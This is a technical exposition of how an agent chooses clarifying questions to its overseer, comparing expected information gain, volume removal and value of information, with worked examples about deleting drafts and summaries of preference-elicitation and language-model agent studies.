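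The agent can also compute a variational bound by fitting an approximation q(θ | y) to the posterior and using it in place of the real one. The result, H(θ) plus the average of log₂ q(θ | y), never exceeds the EIG and gets closer to it as the approximation improves. In the drafts example, the correct posteriors are 0.988 after a "yes" and 0.5 after a "no". Approximating them as 0.95 and 0.5 gives a bound of 0.19 bits, a little below the true EIG of 0.21. An approximation to p(y | x) gives an upper bound in the same way. Ranking questions by a bound is safe only if the gap between the bound and the EIG is about the same for all of them.

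### Choosing one question at a time

Most systems choose questions greedily (or myopically), asking the one with the highest expected information gain at each turn. How much worse this is than planning several questions ahead depends on whether a question can become more valuable as the agent learns.

Suppose a list of questions is fixed in advance and the answers are independent of each other given θ. The expected information gain (EIG) of two questions together is then never more than the sum of their separate EIGs. More generally, adding a question to a list never increases EIG by more than adding it to a shorter list contained in the first (submodularity). A 1978 theorem by George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher then guarantees that a list of k questions built greedily, by adding whichever question most increases the list's EIG at each step, has at least 1 − 1/e, or about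 63%, of the EIG of the best list of k.

This requires the target to be the whole of θ. Suppose two colleagues each prefer one of two naming styles, all four combinations are equally likely, and an agent only needs to find out whether the colleagues prefer the same style. Asking either colleague alone gives no information about whether they match, but asking both gives 1 bit.

An agent that reads each answer before choosing the next question needs a stronger condition, which Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause defined in *Adaptive Submodularity* (2011). The expected benefit of a question must never be negative and must never increase, whatever answers the agent receives. If both hold, the greedy agent achieves at least 63% of the expected value of the best adaptive strategy with the same number of questions.

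The noisy drafts question shows that EIG does not meet the second condition. The question is worth 0.21 bits at first. If the overseer says "no", the agent is at even odds, and a second question about the drafts, with an independent 10% chance of a wrong answer, is worth 0.53 bits, more than double the first. After a "yes", the second question is worth only 0.03 bits. Weighted by the probability of each answer, the second question is worth 0.12 bits, so the value does fall on average.

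*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) used the 1978 theorem to derive a guarantee for greedily maximizing information gain. A follow-up, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), corrected this, stating that there is no such guarantee because information gain is submodular but not adaptive submodular.

Both papers also have a stopping rule. Each question carries a penalty in bits, and the agent stops when no question's EIG exceeds its penalty. The proof compares stopping with asking a fixed list of further questions, so it does not cover an agent that follows up only on surprising answers. Suppose only questions about the drafts remain, each with a penalty of 0.25 bits. The first has an EIG of 0.21, so the rule is to stop. But an agent that asks it, and asks a second only after a "no", gains 0.21 − 0.25 +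 0.18 × (0.53 − 0.25), or about 0.01 bits on average. The rule is therefore not optimal for adaptive questioning, though the loss here is tiny.

One objective that does meet Golovin and Krause's conditions is the total probability of the hypotheses that the answers rule out, provided that the answers are never wrong. But the guarantee allows a large loss of information. If the best strategy would rule out 99% of the probability, the greedy one might rule out only 63% of that amount, leaving 37% of the total. If the hypotheses are equally likely, the greedy strategy then gains 1.4 bits, while the best strategy gains 6.6.

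### Volume removal and hard questions

Roboticists have used a version of this objective, called volume removal, to learn what people want from a robot. The robot shows a person two possible movements, the person picks the better one, and the robot updates its belief about the weights in a linear reward function. Because people make mistakes, an answer lowers the probability of the weights that fit it badly but doesn't rule them out. The expected amount removed is

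1 − Σ p(y | x)²,

which depends only on how evenly the predicted answers are split. Like the entropy of the answer, it has no second term to account for noise.

In 2019, Bıyık and colleagues proved that a useless question maximises the volume removal objective. With two options, the highest possible value is 0.5, and the robot reaches it by showing the same movement twice. The person has to pick at random, so each answer has probability one half and the robot learns nothing. Information gain gives this question a value of zero, the lowest possible. Volume removal had worked in earlier studies only because the objective is hard to optimise, and the search tends to get stuck on other questions before it finds this one.

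The objective also favours options that are nearly identical. A car that is equally unsure about all merging speeds between 20 and 30 mph might ask whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph. This splits the range in half, but few people could tell the two speeds apart. Maximising information gain instead favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently. If half the plausible weights make the person near-certain to choose one option, and the other half make them near-certain to choose the other, the question yields almost a full bit of information.

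Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks, including driving and tossing an object into a basket. For each task they drew 100 random sets of true weights and let each method choose from 500,000 possible comparisons. With information gain, the robot's belief approached the true weights faster on all four tasks, and the simulated people gave fewer wrong answers. Adding an "about equal" option helped volume removal, because comparing two identical movements was no longer its best question, but it still learned more slowly than information gain.

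They also tested the methods with 15 people in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 people on a real robot arm. In each task, each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them.

| Measure | Driving | Tossing | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-gain questions rated easier | yes, p < 0.005 | yes, p < 0.005 | yes, p < 0.005 |
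| Fewer pairs that people could not tell apart | yes, p < 0.05 | yes, p < 0.005 | not significant |
| Final behaviour preferred | yes, p < 0.05 | yes, p < 0.05 | not tested |

The 2020 follow-up by Bıyık and colleagues includes the same comparison with the same participants, so it is not an independent replication. Its main addition is that the person can demonstrate the task before the questions begin. In simulations with volume removal on three tasks, one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons taught the robot as much as 20 to 35 comparisons without a demonstration. Bıyık and colleagues also argue that a robot should collect passive data such as demonstrations first, because these data are equally informative at any time, while the questions improve as the robot learns more. By the same reasoning, an agent should read the files in the folder before it asks about them.

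Volume removal is a weak baseline, however, and a more basic test is to compare information gain with choosing questions at random. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) did this with 10 people who taught a robot to play a form of mini-golf. Each person privately assigned scores to eight targets and then compared pairs of shots. The reward model was a Gaussian process, which can represent curved functions as well as straight ones. After 15 questions chosen by information gain, it predicted 74% of the person's answers to new comparisons, against 62% after 15 random questions. Participants rated the robot's final shot 6.9 out of 9 with information gain and 5.1 with random questions. Both differences were significant, although each person answered only five test questions.

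A third condition combined information gain with a linear reward model, which can't represent a preference for a target in the middle of the range. It also predicted 62% of the answers, and its final shot scored only 3.4. In this study, well-chosen questions did not make up for a model that couldn't represent what people wanted.

### Neural reward models

The robotics studies had few parameters, so the robot could sample from its belief directly. This is hard with a neural network, which has far more weights. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) restricts the belief to 200 directions in the space of weights. Its method, PreferenceEKF, updates a Gaussian belief over these directions after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. It then draws 100 reward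 models from the belief and uses them to estimate the EIG of each comparison.

Zhou and Biyik compared information gain with two common alternatives. Entropy sampling picks the comparison whose answer is hardest to predict. Disagreement sampling picks the one where the sampled models differ most about which option the person will prefer. The difference shows up even with only two equally plausible reward models:

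| Probability of choosing the first option, under each model | Entropy of the answer | Do the models disagree? | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 bit | no | 0 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 1 bit | yes | 0.0003 bits |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1 bit | yes | 0.71 bits |

Entropy sampling scores all three comparisons equally. Disagreement sampling avoids the first but scores the second and third equally, because it counts only which option each model ranks higher.

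The experiments covered 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 comparisons per run and 12 runs per task. Zhou and Biyik combined each criterion with five ways of representing the belief and measured how well the learned rewards predicted held-out comparisons. Information gain performed best overall, followed by disagreement and then entropy. With disagreement or entropy, the two strongest methods, PreferenceEKF and a sampler that treats only the network's last layer as uncertain, did no better than with randomly chosen comparisons.

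Information gain itself did not always beat random choice clearly. The table shows how much it improved each method's score, which combines accuracy with speed of learning:

| Representation of the belief | Improvement over random choice | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Dropout (switching off random parts of one network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |
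| Laplace (a Gaussian fitted around the best weights) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer sampling | 0.03 | < 0.001 |

The benefit was significant for three methods, too small to distinguish from chance for PreferenceEKF, and absent for dropout. The quality of the belief often mattered more. With questions chosen by information gain in every case, PreferenceEKF scored 0.25 higher than dropout and 0.21 higher than Laplace. An EIG estimate depends on the agent's belief, so a poor approximation of that belief can lead the agent to ask the wrong questions.

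All these answers came from a simulated person with a single reward function, who made mistakes on roughly 5 to 15% of the comparisons. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from crowd workers instead, none of the five methods predicted those answers well. The researchers attribute this to the workers wanting different things, which a belief centred on one set of preferences can't represent.

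## Value of information: whether an answer would change the decision

An agent that maximises expected information gain asks about the naming style first, although a wrong style costs 1 and deleting drafts that the overseer wanted costs 100. Value of information (VoI) brings these losses into the choice of question. It is the amount by which the agent expects its decision to improve if it hears the answer before acting:

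VoI(x) = Σ p(y | x) · maxₐ E[U(θ, a) | x, y] − maxₐ E[U(θ, a)].

The sum runs over the possible answers. The agent computes it in three steps:

1. Find the best action under the current belief and note its expected utility.
2. For each possible answer, update the belief, find the best action under the new belief and note its expected utility.
3. Average the results of step 2, weighted by the probability of each answer, and subtract the result of step 1.

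The agent then subtracts the cost of asking each question from that question's VoI. It asks the question with the largest difference if that difference is positive. Otherwise it stops asking and acts.

### The folder in losses

If the agent acts without asking, it keeps the drafts, because deleting them has an expected loss of 0.1 × 100 = 10 and keeping them has an expected loss of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. Whichever naming style it picks has a 75% chance of being wrong, which adds an expected loss of 0.75, for a total of 2.55. A truthful answer about the drafts removes the 1.8, and a truthful answer about the style removes the 0.75.

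| Question | Expected loss after the answer | VoI | EIG in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| May I delete the drafts? | 0.75 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| Which naming style? | 1.80 | 0.75 | 2.00 |
| The drafts, with one answer in ten wrong | 1.93 | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Which subfolder first? | 2.55 | 0 | 0 |

The order of the first two questions is now reversed. With a penalty of 1 per question, the agent gains a net 0.8 by asking about the drafts and would lose 0.25 by asking about the style. So it asks about the drafts, follows the answer, and picks a style at random. It would ask both questions if the penalty were below 0.75, and neither if it were above 1.8.

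Asking is valuable only if the overseer grants permission, which has probability 0.9. In that case, the agent deletes the drafts and saves 2. If the overseer refuses, the agent keeps the drafts, as it would have done without asking.

When one answer in ten is wrong, permission is worth less. An agent that receives permission is 98.8% sure that it may delete the drafts, so deleting has an expected loss of 1.22, against 1.98 for keeping. Permission therefore reduces the expected loss by 0.76, and the agent receives it 82% of the time, so the question is worth 0.62. If asking adds a loss of 1, the agent keeps the drafts without asking.

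A follow-up question can score high on one criterion and low on the other. Suppose the agent could ask about the drafts again, with an independent 10% chance of a wrong answer. After a "yes", the second question provides only 0.03 bits of expected information, but it reduces expected loss by 0.90 because a "no" would stop the deletion. After a "no", it provides 0.53 bits but doesn't reduce expected loss, because the agent will keep the drafts whatever the answer.

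### When an answer can do harm

VoI is never negative if the agent's model is right and the answer is free. Let a₀ be the action the agent would take without asking. The posteriors average to the prior, so the expected utility of a₀, averaged over the answers, is the same as before the question. After each answer the agent can still take a₀ or switch to a better action, so asking can't lower its expected utility. VoI is zero when a₀ remains a best action after every answer.

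An answer can lower the utility that the agent expects, as bad news does. The statistician Morris DeGroot argues in *Changes in Utility as Information* that such an answer still has value. Its value should be measured by comparing the best plan after the answer with the old plan, using the new belief to evaluate both. Measured this way, no single answer has negative value.

The guarantee depends on the response model. In the first worked example, the agent asked a hurried overseer, "Do you still need the old drafts?" An overseer who wanted to keep the drafts would still carelessly answer "no" 20% of the time. An agent that expects truthful answers would value this question at 1.8 and delete the drafts after a "no". Its true expected loss on the drafts would be 2.09, compared with 1.8 if it kept them without asking. An agent with the right response model would keep the drafts after either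 answer, so it would value the question at zero.

### Information gain as one decision among many

Expected information gain (EIG) is VoI for a particular decision. Suppose the agent's final act is to report a probability distribution q over the hypotheses, and its utility is log₂ q(θ), the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth. Its best report is its actual belief, which has an expected utility of Σ p(θ) log₂ p(θ) = −H(θ). Putting this into the VoI formula gives H(θ) − Σ p(y | x) H(θ | x, y), which is the definition of EIG. Bernardo (1979) established this link in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*.

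Other decisions lead to other measures of uncertainty. Neiswanger, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Bayesian Optimization with Decision-theoretic Entropies*, take up a definition from statistical decision theory in which the entropy of a belief is the expected loss of the best available action:

H(p) = minₐ Σ p(θ) ℓ(θ, a),

where ℓ is the loss. VoI is then the expected fall in this entropy. The table applies four decisions to the same question about the drafts, with one answer in ten wrong. The units differ between rows.

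| Decision after the answer | Entropy before | Expected entropy after | VoI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a probability, scored by the log rule | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Report a probability, with squared error as the loss | 0.090 | 0.055 | 0.035 |
| Guess what the overseer wants, losing 1 if wrong | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Keep or delete, with the losses of the folder | 1.80 | 1.18 | 0.62 |

An agent that only has to guess what the overseer wants gains nothing by asking the question, because neither answer would give it a reason to change its guess. Its best guess before asking is that the overseer wants them deleted. That is still the best guess after a "yes", and after a "no" it is as good as the alternative.

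Conversely, DeGroot shows that any suitably regular measure of information under which an answer is never harmful on average is the VoI of some decision. An agent that maximises EIG has therefore also adopted a utility function, under which two bits about the style are worth four times as much as half a bit about the drafts.

Neiswanger and colleagues study how to find the best setting of an expensive process, where the goal of the search depends on the choice of entropy. With Shannon entropy, the goal is to locate the best setting, whereas with a loss equal to the shortfall in performance, it is only to end at a setting that performs well. Under the first criterion, an agent choosing between two nearly equal folder layouts would keep asking which is better, while under the second it would pick one.

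### Asking people about their preferences

Researchers in preference elicitation, the study of how software can learn what a person wants by asking, used VoI long before language models. Classical decision analysis needs the person's full utility function before it can recommend anything. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) argued that there are often too many outcomes to ask about, so they treated the utilities as uncertain. Their method asks the question with the highest VoI, updates its distribution over utility functions, and repeats until the expected loss from its recommendation falls below a set threshold. If the expected loss stays above the threshold and no available question can reduce it, this method would keep asking, while an agent that compares VoI with the cost of asking would act.

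*Active Collaborative Filtering* (Boutilier, Zemel and Marlin, 2003) reports an early test of VoI on real preferences, using film ratings from the EachMovie dataset, with 1,003 films and 5,831 people. The system could ask a person to rate one more film before it recommended one, and the test measured how far the recommendation fell short of the best film it could have chosen. Questions chosen by VoI reduced this shortfall significantly more than random ones, especially when the system started with few ratings. Asking about the film whose ratings had the highest entropy did about as well as asking at random. That entropy measured how much ratings varied across the population, which is different from EIG, so the result shows the weakness of asking unpredictable questions but does not test information gain.

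People can find it hard to compare complete products. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2005) instead uses questions about small groups of attributes, and its method computed the value of information fast enough for interactive use in a problem with 26 variables. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (Biyik, Yao and colleagues, 2023) extends elicitation to qualities without an agreed definition, such as how funny a film is.

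Choosing which two items to ask a user to compare is hard in a large catalogue, because a million items form about 500 billion pairs. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) builds on a 2010 theorem by Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier that makes the search easier. For any pair of items, the system can work out what it would recommend after each possible choice, then ask the user to compare those two recommendations instead. If people always choose the item they prefer, the new question is worth at least as much as the old one.

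The reason is that a person who would have received the first recommendation can now choose whichever of the two they prefer, and the system can deliver their choice. Repeating the replacement until the pair stops changing usually finds a good question quickly when there are few items. If people make mistakes, the replacement can lose value, up to a limit the theorem specifies. Vendrov and colleagues handle larger catalogues by letting the items' attributes vary continuously, improving the question by gradient ascent, and then moving to the nearest real items. The theorem suggests that the agent with the folder offer layouts it would be willing to deliver, rather than artificial examples chosen to test one feature.

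### Questions that pay off only together

Most of these methods are myopic, and Boutilier and colleagues warned that this can lead to poor choices. Two questions may be valuable together even if each is worthless alone. Suppose two coworkers share the drafts, and the agent may delete them only if both have finished with them. Each coworker has a 0.95 chance of having finished, independently of the other, so the chance that both have is about 0.9, much as before.

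If the agent learns that the first colleague has finished, it is 95% sure that it may delete the drafts. Deleting still has an expected loss of 5, against 1.9 for keeping, so the agent keeps them. It also keeps them if the colleague still needs them. The first question therefore has a VoI of zero on its own, as does the second, so a myopic agent asks neither. But asking both has a VoI of 1.8, because the agent can safely delete the drafts if both colleagues have finished. If each question adds a loss of 0.5, an agent that asks the second colleague only if the first has finished still gains about 0.83 on average.

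A milder version of the trap occurs with a single overseer who gets one answer in ten wrong. If each question subtracts 0.7 from utility, the first question about the drafts is not worth asking on its own, because its VoI is only 0.62. But after a "yes", the second question has a VoI of 0.90, so a plan that includes it gains 0.08 on average.

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, treated elicitation as a sequential decision, in which the value of a question includes the value of the best questions that might follow. If V(b) is the value of holding belief b, then

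V(b) = max { maxₐ E[U(θ, a)], maxₓ Σ p(y | x) V(b after y) − c },

where c is the question cost. The first term is the value of acting now and the second the value of asking and continuing in the best way. The model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard description of acting over time when part of the situation is hidden.

The equation can rarely be solved exactly, and the computation needed grows quickly as the system looks further ahead. With five candidate questions and one simulated reply for each of five possible intents, looking one question ahead takes 25 simulated replies, and looking two ahead takes another 625.

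Two remedies require less computation. The agent can treat "Have you both finished with the drafts?" as one question, which is worth 1.8 if the reply covers both colleagues. It can also use information gain to measure partial progress. The first colleague's answer gives 0.19 bits about whether the agent may delete the drafts, even though that answer alone cannot change the action.

### Stopping according to the stakes

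Many language-model agents ask until their confidence passes a threshold, whatever a mistake would cost. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, replaced the threshold with the VoI rule. At each turn, their agent works as follows:

1. The language model assigns probabilities to a list of candidate intents, diagnoses or other hypotheses.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as "yes" and "no".
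3. For each question, it predicts the answer that each hypothesis would lead to, which gives the probability of each answer.
4. It adds each hypothetical answer to the conversation and estimates the probabilities again.
5. The agent computes every question's VoI, subtracts the cost, and asks the best question if the result is positive. Otherwise it acts.

In step 4, the model estimates the new probabilities by judgement instead of calculating them with Bayes' rule, so the posteriors may not average to the prior. The proof that VoI cannot be negative assumes that they do, so it does not strictly apply here.

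Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. In a guessing game, the agent had to identify one of 100 animals for a reward of 1. In medical diagnosis, it had to identify one of 15 conditions for a reward of 10, using records of real doctor-patient conversations. In flight recommendation, it saw five of a person's earlier choices and had to predict which of three new flights the person would prefer. In online shopping, the researchers removed details such as size and colour from the instruction, and GPT-4o scored the purchase against the intended product.

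The researchers compared VoI with four baselines: asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to stop, and stopping at a confidence threshold. They tried several settings for the fixed number and the threshold, and used the best one for the comparison. By their count, VoI matched or beat the best baseline in 18 of 20 conditions.

The detailed results are slightly less favourable. They combine the two guessing tasks, leaving twelve combinations of model, task and cost. VoI was level or ahead in nine of these and narrowly behind in three, so the count of 18 seems to include near-ties. The closest competitor was sometimes a very simple method. With GPT-4.1 and a cost of 0.01, VoI scored 14.14 on the guessing tasks and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49, but allowing up to 20 questions every time scored 14.40. VoI did best on flights, where with GPT-4.1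 it earned the same reward with an average of 1.5 questions as a fixed plan did with four.

In a separate experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers varied the question cost on the guessing tasks:

| Question cost | Best baseline | Its utility | Utility with VoI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | stop at 90% confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | stop at 90% confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | always ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
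| 0.10 | stop at 50% confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The best baseline changes with the cost of asking, while the VoI agent needs no retuning. But at the highest cost, the VoI agent did worse than an agent that never asks. A correctly computed VoI rule cannot do worse on average, because it asks only when the expected improvement exceeds the cost. The model must have overestimated how much its questions would help. Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates makes this more likely, because the highest estimate is often the one with the largest upward error.

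Two examples, both with a cost of 0.05, show how the stakes affect when the VoI agent stops asking questions. In the animal game, VoI had fallen to 0.05 after eight questions, when the model was 55% confident in "alpaca". The VoI agent stopped there and was right. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold continued to question 17 and gave the same answer. In the medical case, the threshold agent stopped after nine questions, 90% confident in a wrong diagnosis of irritable bowel syndrome. VoI was still 0.70 at that point because a correct diagnosis was worth 10, so the VoI agent continued to question 13, and its diagnosis changed to constipation.

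### Asking, acting and being corrected

An agent can also learn by acting, if the overseer tells it what it got wrong. Suppose asking about the naming style and being corrected afterwards each carry a penalty of 0.3, and a correction fully undoes the mistake. Picking a style at random then carries an average penalty of 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.225, because one pick in four is right, so the agent should pick a style and wait for any correction instead of asking. This doesn't work for deleting the drafts, because a correction can't bring them back.

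REVOIR (Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning), a method by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, includes corrections in the calculation. Let R(b) be the expected reward of the agent's proposed action under belief b, minus the cost to the overseer of reading the result. Let b′ be the belief after the overseer's next message. Then

V_act(b) = R(b) + E[R(b′) − cost of the correction],

V_ask(b) = E[V_act(b′)] − cost of the question − cost of the answer.

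The second term in V_act counts only the cases in which the overseer makes a correction. The agent asks a question when V_ask is larger than V_act. If corrections are impossible, V_act equals R(b), and the rule becomes the usual comparison of the value of information with the question cost.

In the first of two tests, a language model proposed five possible intents and five questions, then simulated one reply to each question for each intent. To save computation, REVOIR estimated the probability of a correction as one minus the weight of the most likely intent. Its penalty for a message's length was zero up to the word budget, then rose steadily to 1 at twice the budget.

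The test used CondAmbigQA, a dataset of 2,000 ambiguous questions such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, both played the overseer and graded the final answer from 0 to 1. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also built REIGN, a copy of REVOIR that replaces the task reward with the log score of the belief and so maximises information gain minus cost. Because the two share everything else, the comparison isolates the criterion. These are results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B, where clarifications include both questions and corrections:

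| Can the overseer correct? | Word budget (agent, overseer) | REVOIR: clarifications | Score | REIGN: clarifications | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | 100, 50 | 1.9 | 0.537 | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| no | 400, 200 | 5.6 | 0.553 | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| yes | 100, 50 | 2.2 | 0.564 | 3.6 | 0.560 |
| yes | 400, 200 | 3.9 | 0.562 | 10.2 | 0.556 |

For comparison, the same model scored 0.495 when it answered directly and 0.619 when it saw the correct answer and only had to phrase it. The differences in score between the two criteria are small. At its best setting with corrections, REIGN scored slightly higher than REVOIR, 0.577 against 0.569, but it needed 6.9 clarifications while REVOIR needed 3.6. The main benefit of VoI here is that the system stops asking once a more certain belief would no longer improve the answer. REVOIR also asked fewer questions at every budget when the overseer could correct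 it than when the overseer could not, while REIGN asked about as many either way.

A third method had the highest score without corrections, 0.564. It generated 20 candidate responses at each turn, used a majority vote to decide whether to ask a question, and picked the best candidate. This took more than three times as many tokens as REVOIR's largest budget. With more effort for ordinary reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions and did not become consistently more accurate.

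REVOIR proposed only one final answer per belief in this test, which weakens the theoretical guarantee. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues prove a bound on how much reward this can lose on average. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each proposed answer has a 70% chance of earning within 0.05 of the best possible reward. The agent then falls short of the best reward by at most 0.335 on average with one proposal, and by at most 0.052 with five. A free question is guaranteed to help only if its expected benefit exceeds this shortfall.

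The second test, ADAPT, has an agent prepare meals in a text simulation with more than 230 objects. The person has hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first, and the score is the share of these preferences satisfied. Given examples of people's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% for people whose profiles were among the examples and 56.0% for new people. The strongest trained competitor, fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, reached 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored about six points higher than an agent that always asks. Without the examples, it still reached 51.5% and 49.5% for the same two groups.

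This result is larger than the one on CondAmbigQA, but it is weaker evidence about the criterion because REVOIR differs from the ADAPT baselines in how it tracks its belief and selects plans, as well as in how it decides to ask. Keeping a separate belief for each kind of preference improved its results substantially.

Sometimes the best response to ambiguity is an action that suits every hypothesis. In CondAmbigQA, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often listed the actors from all versions of a film. When the model used more than minimal reasoning, these direct answers outscored every interactive method tested with it. VoI explains this result, since no question can improve an answer that already satisfies every intent. However, the grader did not penalise length, and an overseer who wanted one name might have preferred a question.

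### Losses that someone has to supply

VoI depends on utilities, so an error in them can lead an agent to skip a question that would have prevented harm. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the overseer wants the drafts, and the agent rates the loss of wanted drafts at 5 instead of 100. The agent then calculates an expected loss of 0.5 from deleting them and values the question at 0.5. If asking carries a loss of 1, the agent deletes the drafts without asking, although the true expected loss from deleting them is 10. A false belief can have the same effect. An agent that rates the loss correctly but puts the chance at 0.5% also values the question at 0.5.

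Overestimating the loss does less damage in this example. If the agent rates the loss at 1,000, it still keeps the drafts by default, and the question is still worth 1.8. An agent that is unsure how bad a loss would be should use the probability-weighted average of the possible losses rather than the most likely one. If it thinks the loss is probably 5 but has a 5% chance of being 2,000, the average is about 105, so the agent asks.

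Neither of the two language-model systems solves the problem of where utilities come from. Dong and colleagues set the rewards by hand, making a correct diagnosis worth ten times as much as a correctly identified animal. In CondAmbigQA, REVOIR relied on a language model to score each answer, and its word budgets put no penalty on a short question, however many came before it. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question and acknowledge that modelling the real burden on people is an open problem. In all of these tests, a wrong action earned little or nothing but did no damage. The argument for VoI is clearest when one mistake would do far more harm than the task is worth, and that case remains untested.

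All the conversations also used simulated overseers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues made the simulated overseer brush off a fifth of its chances to clarify with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR still had the highest score without corrections, although its response model did not account for such replies. The researchers also asked nine people to judge whether the final answers in recorded conversations would have satisfied them. Their judgments matched the simulation's on 72 of 89 conversations, but they agreed with only eight of its 18 unsatisfactory ratings. A simulated overseer that is stricter than a real one makes further clarification look more useful than it would be in practice.

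## Uncertainty about the goal and uncertainty about labels

Whichever criterion an agent uses, someone has to decide what the agent should learn from the answers. In the folder example, the agent could try to learn the overseer's rule for deleting files, or it could ask whether to delete each file. A label is the correct output for a single input, such as "delete" for one file. Requesting labels is the standard method of active learning, a branch of machine learning where a model selects training examples for a person to label. An agent that works this way may ask hundreds of questions that one answer about the rule would have settled. But people are often better at judging a particular file than at stating a rule.

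### Colour or shape

*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a classifier trained only on red squares and blue circles. The overseer has put the squares in one class and the circles in the other, so they may be sorting by colour or by shape. The correct class for a blue square depends on which one they intend.

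Suppose the two goals are equally likely, and the agent can request the label of either a blue square or a blurred photograph that is equally likely to show a red square or a blue circle. Each label has 1 bit of uncertainty. A truthful label for the blue square reveals the goal, and therefore the label of every other blue square. The label of the blurred photograph reveals only what that photograph shows, because the label of a red square doesn't depend on the goal, and neither does the label of a blue circle. An agent that requests the least predictable label has no reason to prefer one image to the other.

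The agent could also ask, "Are you sorting by colour or by shape?" If the overseer answers correctly 90% of the time, the answer gives 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about the goal. People may find it easier to put a blue square in the right pile than to describe their own rule. If they label blue squares correctly 95% of the time, a label gives 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits, so the agent learns more about the goal by requesting a label than by asking about the goal directly.

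The target variable and the form of the question are therefore separate choices. The target is the unknown whose uncertainty the agent wants to reduce, and the form is what the overseer sees:

| What the agent wants to learn | General question | Request for a label |
|---|---|---|
| The goal | "Are you sorting by colour or by shape?" | the label of a blue square |
| Labels | "What did the broken camera photograph?" | the label of a blurred image |

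The question about the camera might settle a hundred blurred images at once, but it says nothing about the goal.

### Splitting the information

Let g be the goal and η the details that affect an answer but are irrelevant to the goal, such as what a blurred image shows. The chain rule of information theory splits what an answer y reveals into two parts:

I(g, η; y) = I(g; y) + I(η; y | g).

Here I(g; y) is the expected information gain (EIG) about the goal, and I(η; y | g) is the information that the answer would give about the details if the agent already knew the goal. With the same 95% reliability for both labels, the split is:

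| Question | Goal and details together | Goal | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of a blue square | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| "Colour or shape?" | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Label of a blurred image | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |

An agent that maximises EIG about everything it doesn't know would ask about the blurred image instead of the goal. EIG already discounts random answers, such as an indifferent overseer's choice of which subfolder to start with. But the overseer knows what the blurred image shows, so the answer is informative. To avoid asking about the image, the agent has to maximise EIG about the goal g alone.

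Classical design has a counterpart called D_s-optimality, where the s stands for a subset of the parameters. If M is the information matrix, divided into blocks for g and η, its determinant factors as

det M = det(M_gg − M_gη M_ηη⁻¹ M_ηg) · det M_ηη.

A D-optimal design maximises the whole product, while a D_s-optimal design maximises only the first factor, which measures how precisely the answers determine g when η is also unknown. In the linear-Gaussian model, if M also includes the information in the prior, taking logarithms turns this product into the chain rule, up to constants.

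Suppose the agent is learning how much the overseer cares about file names and subfolders, but only the weight on file names matters. The agent uses a share s of its questions on (1,0), which shows only the file-name feature, and the rest on (0,1), which shows only the subfolder feature. The first factor then equals s, so the D_s-optimal agent asks only about file names. It needs half as many answers as a D-optimal agent to learn that weight equally well.

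The result changes if the agent can't show file names without subfolders, so that its questions are (1,1) and (0,1). The first factor is then s(1 − s), which is largest when s is one half. The agent now has to use half its questions to ask about subfolders alone, because it must know their contribution to subtract it from the other answers. Asking about an irrelevant detail can therefore be useful if that detail also affects the answers about the goal.

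### When to ask about the goal

The number of decisions that depend on the goal matters most. Suppose each wrong label costs 1 and the agent will have to classify m blue squares. Without asking, it expects to get half of them wrong. The table shows how many errors it expects to avoid with each question:

| Question | One blue square | 200 blue squares |
|---|---|---|
| "Colour or shape?", 90% reliable | 0.40 | 80 |
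| Label of a blue square, 95% reliable | 0.45 | 90 |
| Label of a blurred image, 95% reliable | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With one blue square, learning the goal is worth no more than learning what one blurred image shows, but with 200 blue squares it is worth about 200 times as much.

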